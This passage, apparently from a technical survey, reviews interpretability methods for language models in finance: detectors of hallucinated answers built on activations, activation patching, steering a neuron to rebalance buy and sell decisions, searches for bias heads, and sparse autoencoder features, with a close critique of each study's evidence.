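In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the two ReDeEP scores to FinQA, the set of questions about company filings that Wang also used. They sampled 3,000 questions and had Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, answer them. They then removed answers with disputed labels and split the remaining 1,852 into 7,799 sentences or similar spans.

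Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so each span gets 448 external context scores, one per head, and 28 parametric knowledge scores, one per layer. Tan and colleagues started with all 476 because, unlike Sun and colleagues, they found no clear link between copying heads and hallucination. They removed redundant scores, which left 341, and trained four kinds of classifier on the rest. The best, a support vector classifier, reached an F1 of 76.6% on held-out spans, compared with 72.9% for logistic regression.

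The detector flags an answer if it flags any span in it. Tan and colleagues tested it on answers from Qwen and from GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model. For GPT-4.1-mini's answers, Qwen read the filing and the answer, and the classifier used Qwen's scores. The table compares the detector with three alternatives, including RAGAS, which here used GPT-4.1 to check answers against the passages. Each cell gives precision / recall / F1 in percent.

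| Detector | Qwen3-0.6B's answers | GPT-4.1-mini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 77.3 / 93.0 / 84.4 | 91.7 / 66.3 / 76.9 |
| RAGAS | 68.5 / 89.8 / 77.7 | 75.3 / 77.1 / 76.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B as judge | 70.3 / 20.3 / 31.5 | 78.8 / 31.3 / 44.8 |
| InterpDetect | 63.9 / 89.8 / 74.7 | 62.9 / 94.0 / 75.4 |

Reading Qwen's internal signals worked far better than asking Qwen for a verdict, much as Rathmayr and colleagues found outside finance. On GPT-4.1-mini's answers, InterpDetect came within two points of GPT-5. But its precision was the lowest of the four in both tests, and a detector can get a high F1 by flagging nearly everything.

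If a share $s$ of answers is bad, flagging every answer gives a recall of 100% and a precision of $s$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2s}{1 + s}$$

Tan and colleagues do not report the size of their test sets, but the percentages in the first test fit a set with 128 bad answers. InterpDetect flagged 180 answers, of which 115 were bad and 65 were good. If those 65 were the only good answers in the set, flagging every answer would score 79.8%, more than InterpDetect's 74.7%. With more good answers, flagging everything would score less, and it would match InterpDetect's score if about 60% of the answers were bad. That share is plausible because 44% of spans in the training data were bad and answers averaged about four spans, so the share of answers with at least one bad span was probably higher than 44%. The result on Qwen's own answers is therefore weak evidence that the detector works.

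The result on GPT-4.1-mini is better. The percentages fit a test set with 83 bad answers and at least as many good ones, so flagging everything would score 66.7% at most. InterpDetect missed five of the bad answers and raised 46 false alarms, while GPT-5 missed 28 and raised five. Which detector is preferable depends on how much worse a missed error is than an unnecessary review. GPT-5 gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so it's unclear how many errors it would have caught if allowed as many false alarms as InterpDetect.

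The computation is also slow for a model of this size. It took 42 seconds per answer on a 24 GB graphics card, mostly because the method projects so many vectors onto the vocabulary.

### Labels made by other detectors

LettuceDetect, a classifier that reads only text, marked the unsupported spans, and two language models judged each answer as a whole. Tan and colleagues kept an answer only if at least one of these judges agreed with LettuceDetect. This filter removed 38% of the answers, probably including many of the hardest. Nobody checked the answers against FinQA's gold answers, so InterpDetect learned to reproduce the labels of text-based detectors, and a high score shows only that it agrees with them. The labels may also penalise GPT-5 where it was right and the weaker judges were wrong.

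One of their examples shows how this differs from checking the final number. Asked how fast one business unit's operating income grew, Qwen divided −2,161 by 10,327 and answered −20.7%, but the correct quotient is −20.9%. LettuceDetect marked both the formula and the result as unsupported, and both judges agreed. If the gold answer is −20.9%, however, Wang's grader would have accepted −20.7% because it is within the 2% tolerance. Wang's detectors and those of Tan and colleagues may therefore be trained on opposite labels for the same answer.

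### Using a small model to check a closed one

In the test on GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen, a small open model, acted as a proxy by reading the closed model's answers alongside the source document. The proxy's scores describe its own processing of the text. If Qwen's feed-forward blocks are unusually active while it reads "10%", that doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini got the figure from memory, because the two models may have stored different facts. A proxy can detect a mismatch between an answer and a document, but it can't establish why the closed model made the mistake.

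The results for other proxies fit this interpretation. In tests by Yeh and colleagues, Llama-2-7B detected Llama-3-8B's hallucinations at least as well as Llama-3-8B did. If the scores mainly captured how the model that wrote the answer used its memory, that model's own activations should have worked better.

In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) compared seven open-weight proxy models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their detector combines measures of attention, feed-forward activity and other internal signals. On RAGTruth, which includes answers from GPT-4 and five other models, every proxy had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84, so the smallest performed nearly as well as the largest. The researchers report similar results for each of the six answering models, but their processed data did not record which model wrote which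 answer, and they formed the groups artificially. These results therefore don't show how well the detector works on GPT-4's answers in particular.

Two of the inputs were the verdict of a separate text-based detector and a count of shared words, so the result doesn't come from activations alone. On a new collection of datasets, the proxies' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on good and bad answers) was 67% to 70%, compared with 75% for MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against a text. Singh and colleagues blame document length, since they had cut training documents to 1,200 characters and the new ones averaged about 3,000. On the longer documents, the relationship between feed-forward activity and hallucination reversed. This is a serious concern for company filings, which run to hundreds of pages.

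A linear probe can also serve as a proxy detector. O'Neill and colleagues trained one on the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of a news summary and got an F1 score of 0.97 to 0.99. The score dropped to 0.75 on the stories with contradictions. Another model wrote the false sentences in the news test on request, and these may be easier to recognise than natural errors.

The researchers then trained another probe on a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and added its direction to that model's activations while it wrote summaries. Pushing the activations one way raised the share of summaries with hallucinations to 86%. Pushing them the other way lowered it to 35% but made 84% of the summaries repetitive. In ordinary text, the Gemma-2-9B probe also gave its lowest scores to repeated passages. These probes may therefore partly measure how new a piece of text is relative to what came before. That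 would help to find invented details, but it could also flag a correct figure that the model had to calculate.

A proxy is still practical for a firm that uses a closed model, provided the proxy beats a good text-based checker on the firm's own documents. MiniCheck's lead suggests that it might not.

### Internal reasoning graphs

A different approach traces each part of an answer back to particular passages. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards through the layers from an output token and divides its score among the earlier tokens according to how much each contributed.

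Hu and colleagues then group the tokens into fragments, such as sentences. For each answer fragment, they average the contributions over its meaningful words, ignoring connecting words such as "thus", and link it to the document fragments and earlier answer fragments that contributed most. These links form a graph of what each part of the answer depended on. In their example, the hallucinated fragment depends more on what the model has already written and less on the document, which is the pattern Lookback Lens detects. Removing the fragments with the largest contributions changed the output more than removing random fragments, which is evidence that the links reflect the model's computation.

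The method uses activations to select which source passages to compare with each fragment of the answer, but a small text model makes the final judgment by checking whether they conflict. The method reached an F1 of 76.6% on RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-7B and 81.8% on those from the 13-billion-parameter version, compared with 73.5% and 75.9% for an earlier method based on relevance propagation.

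These gains are hard to interpret because Hu and colleagues describe recall as the share of correct answers that pass, while some of the baseline figures are only possible if recall means the share of hallucinations caught. The larger model's 81.8% is a modest improvement under the first definition, where calling every answer correct would score 74.7%, but a large one under the second, where calling every answer hallucinated would score 57.5%. Computing the contributions is also slow because it requires a backward pass for every token. But a reviewer can use the graph to find the passages behind a doubtful claim, which a single score doesn't allow.

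### Wrong documents and calculated answers

All these methods assume that the document is right. Sun and colleagues restrict ReDeEP to cases where the retrieved text is accurate and relevant. If a search system returns the uncorrected annual report from the revenue example, the outdated 15% should score better than the correct 10%. Catching the outdated answer requires checking the filing's date and version, because measuring reliance on the document doesn't show whether the document is current.

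Calculated answers are a bigger problem in finance. The 15% revenue growth does not appear in the report, so the model has to calculate it from two figures. If it divides by the wrong year's revenue and answers 13%, every number it used still came from the document. The external context scores could be as high as for the correct answer, because the heads attended to the right table and the answer is still about revenue growth. The parametric knowledge score doesn't clearly help either, because the feed-forward blocks may be just as active during a correct calculation as during a wrong one.

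Wang found many wrong answers on FinQA that used the right figures. Tan and colleagues did not break down their results by type of error, so it's unknown whether InterpDetect catches errors of this kind.

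## Finding the layers, heads and neurons responsible

Measuring how much a model relies on the document doesn't reveal calculation errors, so researchers have also tried to find where in the model a calculation goes wrong. They have looked for the sources of bias in the same way. If a few layers, attention heads or neurons are responsible, a firm could monitor or change them.

A probe can't identify these parts by itself. Showing that a part affects the answer requires an intervention.

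### Activation patching

Activation patching, also known as causal tracing, compares two runs of the same model. Suppose the first prompt is the earlier revenue question, where the right answer is 15%. A second prompt is identical except that revenue in 2024 is $452 million instead of $460 million, which makes the right answer 13%. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and save all the activations. In this clean run, suppose that "15" gets a probability of 0.70.
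2. Run the model on the second prompt. In this corrupted run, "15" gets only 0.10.
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace one activation with the one saved from the same layer and token in the clean run. The later layers continue from the altered activation.
4. Measure how much of the probability of "15" returns.

The usual score divides the gain by the gap between the two runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

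A recovery of 0 means that the replacement did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. Patching the residual stream at four places might give these results:

| Layer | Token | Probability of "15" | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | the 2024 revenue figure | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 5 | last token of the prompt | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 20 | the 2024 revenue figure | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 20 | last token of the prompt | 0.61 | 0.85 |

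In this example, the information that separates 15% from 13% is still at the revenue figure in layer 5. By layer 20, attention heads have copied most of it to the last token, where the answer begins.

Patching the residual stream at the last token in one of the final layers nearly always gives a high recovery, because the model computes the next token from that vector, so a peak there is weak evidence of where the model did the calculation. Patching the output of a single head or feed-forward block is more informative.

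The replacement can also go from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether an activation is necessary for the answer, while the original version tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. The two tests can disagree, for example when two heads carry the same information, because corrupting either one alone may change nothing.

Results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt and which score they use. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that varying these choices could lead to quite different conclusions about which parts of a model matter.

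### The logit lens and gradient screening

Patching 32 layers at each of 1,000 tokens takes 32,000 runs, so researchers often start with a method that needs less compute. The logit lens, which ReDeEP uses to measure feed-forward activity, computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token as if the model had stopped at an earlier layer. If the logit for "15" is 0.4 higher than the logit for "13" before a feed-forward block and 1.9 higher after it, the block added about 1.5 to the difference. A difference of 1.9 makes "15" about 6.7 times as probable as "13", since $e^{1.9} \approx 6.7$. The lens misses indirect effects, such as that of a head whose output matters only because a later layer uses it.

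Gradient screening calculates how fast the lead changes in response to a small change in each activation. A single backward pass through the network gives this rate for every activation. If a neuron's rate is 0.02, raising its value by 1 should raise the lead by about 0.02. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so gradients are useful for choosing which candidates to test but can't confirm them.

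### Arithmetic errors

In *Dissecting the Ledger*, Mirajkar (2025) applied activation patching to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The test used arithmetic questions from ConvFinQA, a conversational version of FinQA. Patching at the figures in the question had a modest effect in layers 12 to 30, and patching at the last token in layer 46 had the largest effect. Mirajkar concludes that the middle layers process the numbers and layer 46 combines the results. Setting layer 46's contribution to zero cut the probability of a wrong answer by 82%, from 0.0522 to 0.0095.

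Mirajkar calls this a "liar circuit", but the evidence doesn't show that layer 46 has any special connection with errors. Removing a layer so close to the output could lower the probability of whatever the model was about to write. Mirajkar did not check whether the probability of correct answers fell just as much, or whether removing a neighbouring layer had the same effect. The peak's location is also unsurprising, since the experiment patched the residual stream at the last token.

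The effects are also small, with patching at the peak raising the probability of the right answer by only 0.0073. Patching this late should restore nearly all of the clean run, so GPT-2 XL probably gave the right answer little more probability on the clean prompts than on the corrupted ones. Before patching, the model gave the wrong answer a probability of about 5%, so it was hardly confident in it. The check that the pattern holds across prompts used only five prompts.

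Mirajkar also trained a linear probe on layer 46, using synthetic questions about revenue and costs. The probe was 98% accurate on synthetic questions about opening and closing share prices, but these may differ from the training questions in little more than vocabulary. Wang's probes, by contrast, transferred poorly between two sets of questions about real filings.

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) included the missing controls in a much larger study, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They examined 3,253 solutions to algebra and calculus problems from five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, looking for errors in which the model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and then continues correctly. One such error led Qwen-2.5-72B to give 323 instead of 83.

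In the logit lens, the wrong sign's lead usually peaked in the last quarter of the network. But the correct sign's lead peaked just as late, except in one model on one of the two tasks. A late peak is therefore a feature of writing any sign, right or wrong, and the same may be true of Mirajkar's layer 46.

Agarwal and colleagues then subtracted a "minus sign" direction from the residual stream. In Llama-3.3-70B, this changed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs to plus signs in calculus problems they had not used to find the direction. Subtracting random directions of the same size had no such effect. None of 72 correct plus signs changed, but correct minus signs also flipped. The direction therefore controls which sign the model writes, whether or not that sign is right, so subtracting it for every answer would create new errors.

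The same method barely worked on Phi-4, although signs of error also emerged late in that model. About 15 of its layers each add to the lead, so changing the lead at a few of them makes little difference. Knowing where an error appears is therefore not enough to predict whether intervening there will correct it.

### Fair-lending questions

Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan (2024), researchers at Discover Financial Services, a US credit card company, made an early attempt to find the heads responsible for a judgment in finance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, they used GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Their clean prompts described a man with a credit score of 600 who qualified for an $80,000 loan and a woman with a score of 800 and the same income who qualified for only $40,000. In the same prompts, they asked the model whether this was a gender-based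 fair-lending violation. The corrupted prompts replaced the woman with a second man, which changed the right answer from "Yes" to "No".

Among the later heads, heads 2 and 7 in layer 10 and head 3 in layer 11 did most to restore "Yes" when patched. Head 6 in layer 9 and head 6 in layer 10 had the opposite effect. The most important tokens were the second applicant's name, the word "She", the word "gender" and the end of the prompt.

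However, the model could barely do the task, so the researchers were looking for the source of a very small difference. Of the total probability the model gave to "Yes" and "No", "Yes" received 50% to 54% on the clean prompts and 45% to 48% on the corrupted ones. The four pairs of prompts differed only in the first man's name.

Patching can also miss heads that compare credit scores with loan amounts, because both prompts in a pair contain the same figures. Such a head would have similar activations in both runs, so patching it would change little. The heads that patching does identify may only encode the applicant's gender.

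The heads also had no fixed role. Head 7 in layer 10 pushed towards "Yes" in the patching experiment, but when Golgoon and colleagues used the logit lens on a different set of fair-lending prompts, it was among the three heads that pushed hardest towards "No".

### The order of two companies

Dimino and colleagues looked for the source of a much larger effect, Qwen2.5 models' tendency to prefer a company because of its position in the question. They used the logit lens to measure how far one company's ticker symbol led the other's at each layer. They also switched off one attention head at a time and recorded how much the lead changed. For example, if switching off a head reduced the lead from 2.0 to 1.4, that head would score 0.6.

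The table shows how many percentage points a company typically gained by moving from second place to first, for each type of question. The last column gives the number of heads that Dimino and colleagues call universal because they recurred across question types and two prompt wordings.

| Model | Gain from being first | Layers with the strongest signal | Universal heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62 to 83 | 12–24 | 5, in layers 16–22 |
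| Qwen2.5-7B | 23 to 83 | 12–24 | 5, in layers 0, 17, 18 and 23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2 to 28 | 32–48 | 13, in layers 25–36 |

In the largest model, most of these heads come before or near the start of the layers with the strongest signal. That makes sense, because what a head adds to the residual stream usually remains visible to the lens in later layers.

Between 40% and 46% of the high-scoring heads were the same for both wordings. This is well above the overlap expected if a random tenth of the heads scored high for each wording, but more than half of the high-scoring heads still changed with the wording.

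Dimino and colleagues selected heads that scored above the 90th percentile. This cutoff always selects some heads, even when the bias is negligible, which may be why the largest model has the most universal heads although order hardly affected most of its answers. The researchers did not test whether switching off all the universal heads together would remove the bias and leave the model able to compare companies, so it's unclear whether a bank could correct the bias this way.

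*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) ran such a test for social bias. The method it examined uses questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. It counts an answer as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines to, then switches off heads that score highly only on unfair answers. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, switching off these heads did not reduce the share of unfair answers. Switching off one set seemed to lower that share by 13 percentage points in Llama, but 31% of the output had become impossible to classify. Switching off heads chosen in the opposite way did affect the models' refusals, so the test could detect a real effect.

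Alam also asked Qwen the same questions with four different instructions, such as to answer briefly or to explain at length. The instruction alone accounted for 64% of the variation in the heads' scores, so the method had found heads that respond strongly to the wording of the prompt.

It is not even clear which layers are responsible for bias. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly found neurons linked to social bias in the final layers, though some models also had them in early layers. Alam found that bias heads were not concentrated in the late layers of either model.

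Researchers who study activations have given less attention to bias related to firm size. *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models* (Dimino, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared about 150 US stocks and found that Qwen models were more confident about larger and more highly valued firms. The study measured confidence from output scores, so it doesn't show which parts of the model are involved.

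### One neuron that shifts buy and sell decisions

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, set out to control a bias, not to explain it. They used Lee and colleagues' test, which balances the arguments for buying and selling each stock, but their score covers all the stocks together:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{buys} - \text{sells}}{\text{buys} + \text{sells}}$$

The score runs from −1 for a model that always sells to 1 for one that always buys, with 0 for an even split. Qwen3-8B scored 0.575, so it bought about 79% of the time.

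A neuron here is a unit in a feed-forward block that adds a stored vector, multiplied by the neuron's value, to the residual stream. Increasing that value by $\Delta$ at every token adds an extra $\Delta$ times the vector at every token. This is a form of steering in which the direction comes from the model's own weights.

Qwen3-8B has more than 400,000 of these neurons, so Park and colleagues first used gradient screening to find those with the most influence on the lead of "buy" over "sell". They divided the stocks into two groups and tested each remaining neuron as follows:

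1. Try different values of $\Delta$ on the first group of stocks and record the score $\pi$ for each.
2. Use these results to estimate the $\Delta$ needed to reach each of several target scores.
3. Apply the same values of $\Delta$ to the second group and measure how far the scores are from their targets.

The calibration error is the root mean square of these differences. If the targets were −0.3, 0 and 0.3 and the neuron produced −0.26, 0.03 and 0.34, the differences would be 0.04, 0.03 and 0.04, and the error would be 0.037. The best neuron in Qwen3-8B, in layer 23, had an error of 0.038. This figure may be slightly too low, because the researchers used the second group both to choose the neuron and to measure its error. The next best neurons, in layers 23 to 26, had errors of 0.048 to 0.108.

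Park and colleagues then chose the $\Delta$ that should bring each model's score to zero.

| Model | Layer of the neuron | Score before | Score after | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23 of 36 | 0.575 | −0.010 | 29.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 26 of 48 | 0.623 | −0.026 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 31 of 48 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 21.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 24 of 48 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
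| Mistral-24B | 28 of 40 | −0.029 | −0.029 | 0% |

In Qwen, the share of buy decisions fell by about 29 percentage points, almost the same as the share of decisions that changed, so nearly all of the changes were from buy to sell. In DeepSeek, the share fell by only 4 points although 21% of decisions changed, so roughly 13% must have gone from buy to sell and 8% from sell to buy. This is possibly because DeepSeek writes out long reasoning before it decides, and a slight disturbance can change a close decision in either direction. A firm that looked only at the average score would miss these changes in both directions.

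The models still responded to evidence after the change. When Park and colleagues varied the mix of arguments for buying and selling, Qwen's decisions shifted about as strongly as before, but the point at which it was equally likely to buy or sell moved close to an even mix. Scores on seven benchmarks, including FinQA, fell by at most 1.6 percentage points.

Instructions had less predictable effects. Warning Qwen that it tended to favour buying lowered its score only from 0.575 to 0.492, while the same warning lowered Llama-4-Scout's from 0.623 to −0.546. Removing the company's name worked slightly better than intervening on the neuron in Llama-4-Scout, giving a score of 0.003, but left Qwen's at 0.401.

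The score combines all the stocks, so a model that scores as neutral could still favour energy companies and undervalue retailers. The right $\Delta$ also depends on the task. Qwen needed −11.44 in the basic test but −34.42 when it worked as an agent that searched transcripts of earnings calls before deciding. In the agent task, the change also increased the emphasis on negative information by 88% in the search queries and by 74% in the final memos.

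### Why control does not show origin

Changing a neuron can shift a model's leaning even if that neuron didn't cause the leaning. Gemma-4-12B and Mistral-24B, for example, had no overall leaning towards buying or selling, so the chosen neuron could not have been causing one. Changing it could still push both models almost all the way from always selling to always buying.

Park and colleagues also tried two standard steering methods, which add a vector to the whole residual stream at one or more layers. Both gave similar control, moving the score up and down in all five models. If many different changes can shift a decision, the success of one of them doesn't show where the decision comes from.

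*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) re-examines attention heads that researchers had linked to truthfulness. With a simple edit, changing these heads improved truthfulness more than changing randomly chosen ones. But after the researchers optimised the edit, changing 16 random heads often made the model's answers just as truthful. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) adds that a successful edit doesn't show that its location was necessary or even the best choice.

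To test whether the layer 23 neuron causes Qwen's leaning, one could hold it at its average value, so that it no longer responds to the prompt, and see whether the leaning changes. One could also compare the neuron's normal values in prompts that produce strong and weak leanings. Whether the neuron is the cause may not matter to a firm that only wants balanced decisions, but it matters to an auditor, because a leaning that starts elsewhere could still affect a task for which nobody has calibrated the neuron.

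### Evidence that the model reads but does not use

A model can also judge poorly by giving too little weight to a relevant fact. A detector that checks answers against the document would miss this if the model states nothing false.

In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) tested for this problem with filings from 12 US companies. For each company, they wrote a paragraph about a specific risk, such as being close to breaching the terms of a loan, and inserted it into a condensed filing. They measured the model's probability of recommending a sale, then compared it with the average probability when they used each of five neutral paragraphs instead. Then they lengthened the prompt with unrelated text. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

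| Prompt length in tokens | Effect on the probability of "sell" | Companies for which the model could state the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2 points | 12 of 12 |
| 8,000 | 0.5 points | 12 of 12 |
| 32,000 | 0.1 points | 12 of 12 |
| 128,000 | 0.4 points | 12 of 12 |

In prompts of 32,000 tokens or more, the risk had no more effect than an irrelevant paragraph inserted in the same way, although the model could still output the details when prompted. More of the effect remained in a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, where it was 3.4 points for the longest prompts.

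The activations at the risk paragraph contained clear signs of risk at every length. At the last token, where the model makes its recommendation, neither of Liu and Liu's two methods for reading activations found any trace of the paragraph, even at 2,000 tokens, when the paragraph did affect the decision. A probe at the last token could therefore miss information that affects the decision.

The model can carry this information forward in two ways. Some layers use ordinary attention, which can access any earlier token, while others compress everything so far into a running summary of fixed size. Liu and Liu tested the summary by processing a document with the risk paragraph but replacing its summary with one from a neutral document. This removed about 65% of the paragraph's effect on the decision. Putting the risky document's summary into a neutral one recreated 44% of the effect. These swaps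 moved the decision score by 0.124 and 0.085, respectively. Swapping summaries between two neutral documents moved it by 0.046 on average, in no consistent direction.

Blocking every attention head from attending to the risk paragraph removed 44–48% of that paragraph's effect, after subtracting the effect of the same block on a neutral paragraph. Blocking only the heads that attended most to the risk paragraph had no clear effect, probably because other heads carried the same information.

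However, one control failed. Blocking attention to an unrelated stretch of text should have had little effect on the score, but for some companies it moved the score by several units, compared with 0.22 for the risk paragraph. Liu and Liu report this and rely instead on the neutral paragraph, which is a sensible comparison because it involves the same place in the document. Still, the failure shows that blocking attention can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the text's content. The 44–48% figure is also a rough estimate because it comes from only 12 companies.

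Another experiment shows how easily activation patching can mislead. Liu and Liu took the outputs of selected heads from a short document containing the risk and inserted them into a run on a 128,000-token version. This moved the score towards selling by 0.206, but outputs from a short neutral document moved it by 0.184, so almost all of the effect came from something other than restoring the lost information about the risk.

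The most effective remedy changed the prompt rather than the activations. Liu and Liu had the model first answer a specific question about the risk, then placed that answer just before the request for a recommendation. This raised the effect at 128,000 tokens from 0.4 to 8.5 percentage points. Repeating the original paragraph in the same place raised it to only 1.3 points.

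## Sparse autoencoder features as readable warning signs

A probe scores how suspicious an answer is but doesn't explain why, and individual neurons and attention heads don't come with readable meanings either. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a short list of active features, many of which have labels such as "credit risk". If a feature were reliably active whenever a model made an error or relied on an applicant's gender, a reviewer could both detect the problem and identify it.

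### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents far more concepts than an activation has numbers, so each number helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that converts the activation into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Many studies use Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models. In Gemma-2-9B, an activation has 3,584 numbers, and one of these SAEs has 131,072 features.

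The encoder turns an activation $x$ into feature values $a$, and the decoder turns these back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

$$a = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold $\theta$ to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_j$ of one feature, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value. Training leaves the language model unchanged and minimises the average, over many activations, of

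$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active features, so a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and worse reconstructions. Some SAEs penalise the sum of the feature values instead of the count.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0) for "loans", (0, 1) for "fraud" and (0.6, 0.8) for "loan fraud". The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, the threshold is 1.8, and the constants $b$ are zero.

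| Activation | Before the threshold | Feature values | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2, 0, 1.2 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2, 1.6, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 |
| (1.3, 1.5) | 1.3, 1.5, 1.98 | 0, 0, 1.98 | (1.19, 1.58) | 0.02 |

The SAE could also describe the second activation as 1.2 of "loans" plus 1.6 of "fraud", but that takes two features, so the penalty favours "loan fraud". The third activation differs from the second by (0.1, −0.1), but its feature values are almost the same. If that small difference separated wrong answers from right ones, a probe on the full activation could use it, while a classifier on the features would lose most of it.

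Features start out as numbered coordinates without names. The usual way to label one is to collect the passages that activate it most and have another language model describe what they share. Neuronpedia, a public website, lists many such labels. Another method adds the feature's direction to the model's activations at the placeholder X in "What is the meaning of the word X?" and lets the model complete the sentence. Tatsat and Shater used this method to find a credit risk feature in Gemma-2B.

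Steering with a feature means adding its direction to the activation:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

Adding a feature's direction to an activation may not have the effect its label suggests. In the example, adding 1.2 times the "loans" direction to the "fraud" activation (0, 2) gives (1.2, 2). The encoder then outputs 2 for "fraud" and 2.32 for "loan fraud", while "loans" stays at zero because 1.2 is below the threshold.

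### Wording and topic as warning signs

Tatsat and Shater of Barclays proposed one warning sign for bias and another for hallucination. For bias, they wrote hypothetical biased statements about loan applicants and looked for features that were consistently very active on them. The warning sign, called the bias ratio, is the share of all active features that belong to this group. They report the ratio for five invented sentences, which are shortened here.

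| Loan text | Bias ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single mother with irregular income, so high risk | 0.41 | flagged |
| Men of this age repay more responsibly than women | 0.40 | flagged |
| Denied because female entrepreneurs often default | 0.36 | flagged |
| Stable job and good credit score | 0.28 | passed |
| Assessed on income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.25 | passed |

All three flagged sentences mention women, and the other two don't mention gender. A search for the words "mother" and "female" would have separated them just as well. The ratio is also 0.25 for a sentence only about income and debt, so many of the "bias" features must respond to loan applications in general.

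More seriously, the ratio measures the model's wording rather than its decisions. A model could reject an applicant because of a name and then write that it had assessed income and debt, the sentence with the lowest score. Detecting this bias requires matched pairs of applications and the model's decisions on them. It may also require features that the SAE lacks, since researchers have found features for race in clinical text but not in mortgage prompts.

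To flag possible hallucinations, Tatsat and Shater added up the values of two features about financial terms and news and divided by the total for all features. If the share was below 20%, the system searched a database of company filings and answered again with the retrieved text. They chose 20% only as an illustration.

This share measures how much an answer is about finance. In the revenue example, the answers 15% and 13% are both about revenue growth, so they should score almost the same. An invented filing deadline in fluent financial language could easily pass. In the one published example, the model was asked how soon a company must file a Form 8-K, which reports major events to the US securities regulator, and it answered that the deadline was typically four business days. The trigger fired, and the new answer gave the same deadline with more detail and a source. The source is useful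 to an analyst, but the example does not show the features detecting an error.

Tatsat and Shater did not test either warning sign against labelled errors or real decisions, so their AUROC, recall and false alarm rate are unknown. They did use human labels in another experiment, where Gemma-2B rated financial statements on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Steering with the credit risk feature raised the number of "very positive" statements it rated correctly from 654 to 953. Some of that gain could have come from steering that generally pushed the model towards stronger ratings. Comparing it with steering by random features at the same strength would help to rule this out.

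### Features for economic topics

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues built a more careful set of financial features in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (first released August 2025, revised November 2026). Most of the 131,072 features in their SAE, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, concern subjects such as cooking or sport. They therefore started from 46 economic topics, such as leverage and monetary policy, rather than labelling every feature, and had a GPT model write short phrases about each topic.

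Chen and colleagues recorded each feature's average value $A_k$ on the phrases for topic $k$, subtracted the feature's average over all topics, and set negative results to zero. They divided each result by the sum of the results to get a share $\pi_k$ for each topic, and scored the feature for that topic as $A_k \pi_k$. For example, if there were only three topics, a feature that averages 6 on derivatives, 5 on hedging and 1 on inflation would have an overall average of 4. The excesses would be 2, 1 and 0, the shares 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the scores 4, 1.67 and 0, so they would assign the feature to derivatives. They then dropped features that responded to too many topics or contributed little to their own, which left 7,278 features.

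The researchers tested the labels by steering the model with the top features for one topic at a time and asking it for three economic concepts. In nearly every case, the words it produced fitted the topic, which is reasonable evidence for the labels. For example, steering with the features for derivatives produced "option" and "straddle".

To measure how much each feature mattered to a forecast, they multiplied its value by the rate at which it changed the model's preference for "increase" over "decrease", then added up the results over all tokens. This applies the gradient method from the previous section to the features. Features about corporate finance accounted for 61% of the total in forecasts of business investment. In forecasts of the interest rate on top-rated corporate bonds, features about financial markets had the largest share, 31%.

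They asked the model to weight the 46 topics by importance and compared its answers with these contributions. The two were somewhat correlated for most of the 14 economic variables, but the correlation was not statistically significant for four, including the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a model's stated reasons as a record of its computation. Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself, though, because the model gave its weights in response to a different prompt and the contributions are approximations that leave out every feature outside the 46 topics.

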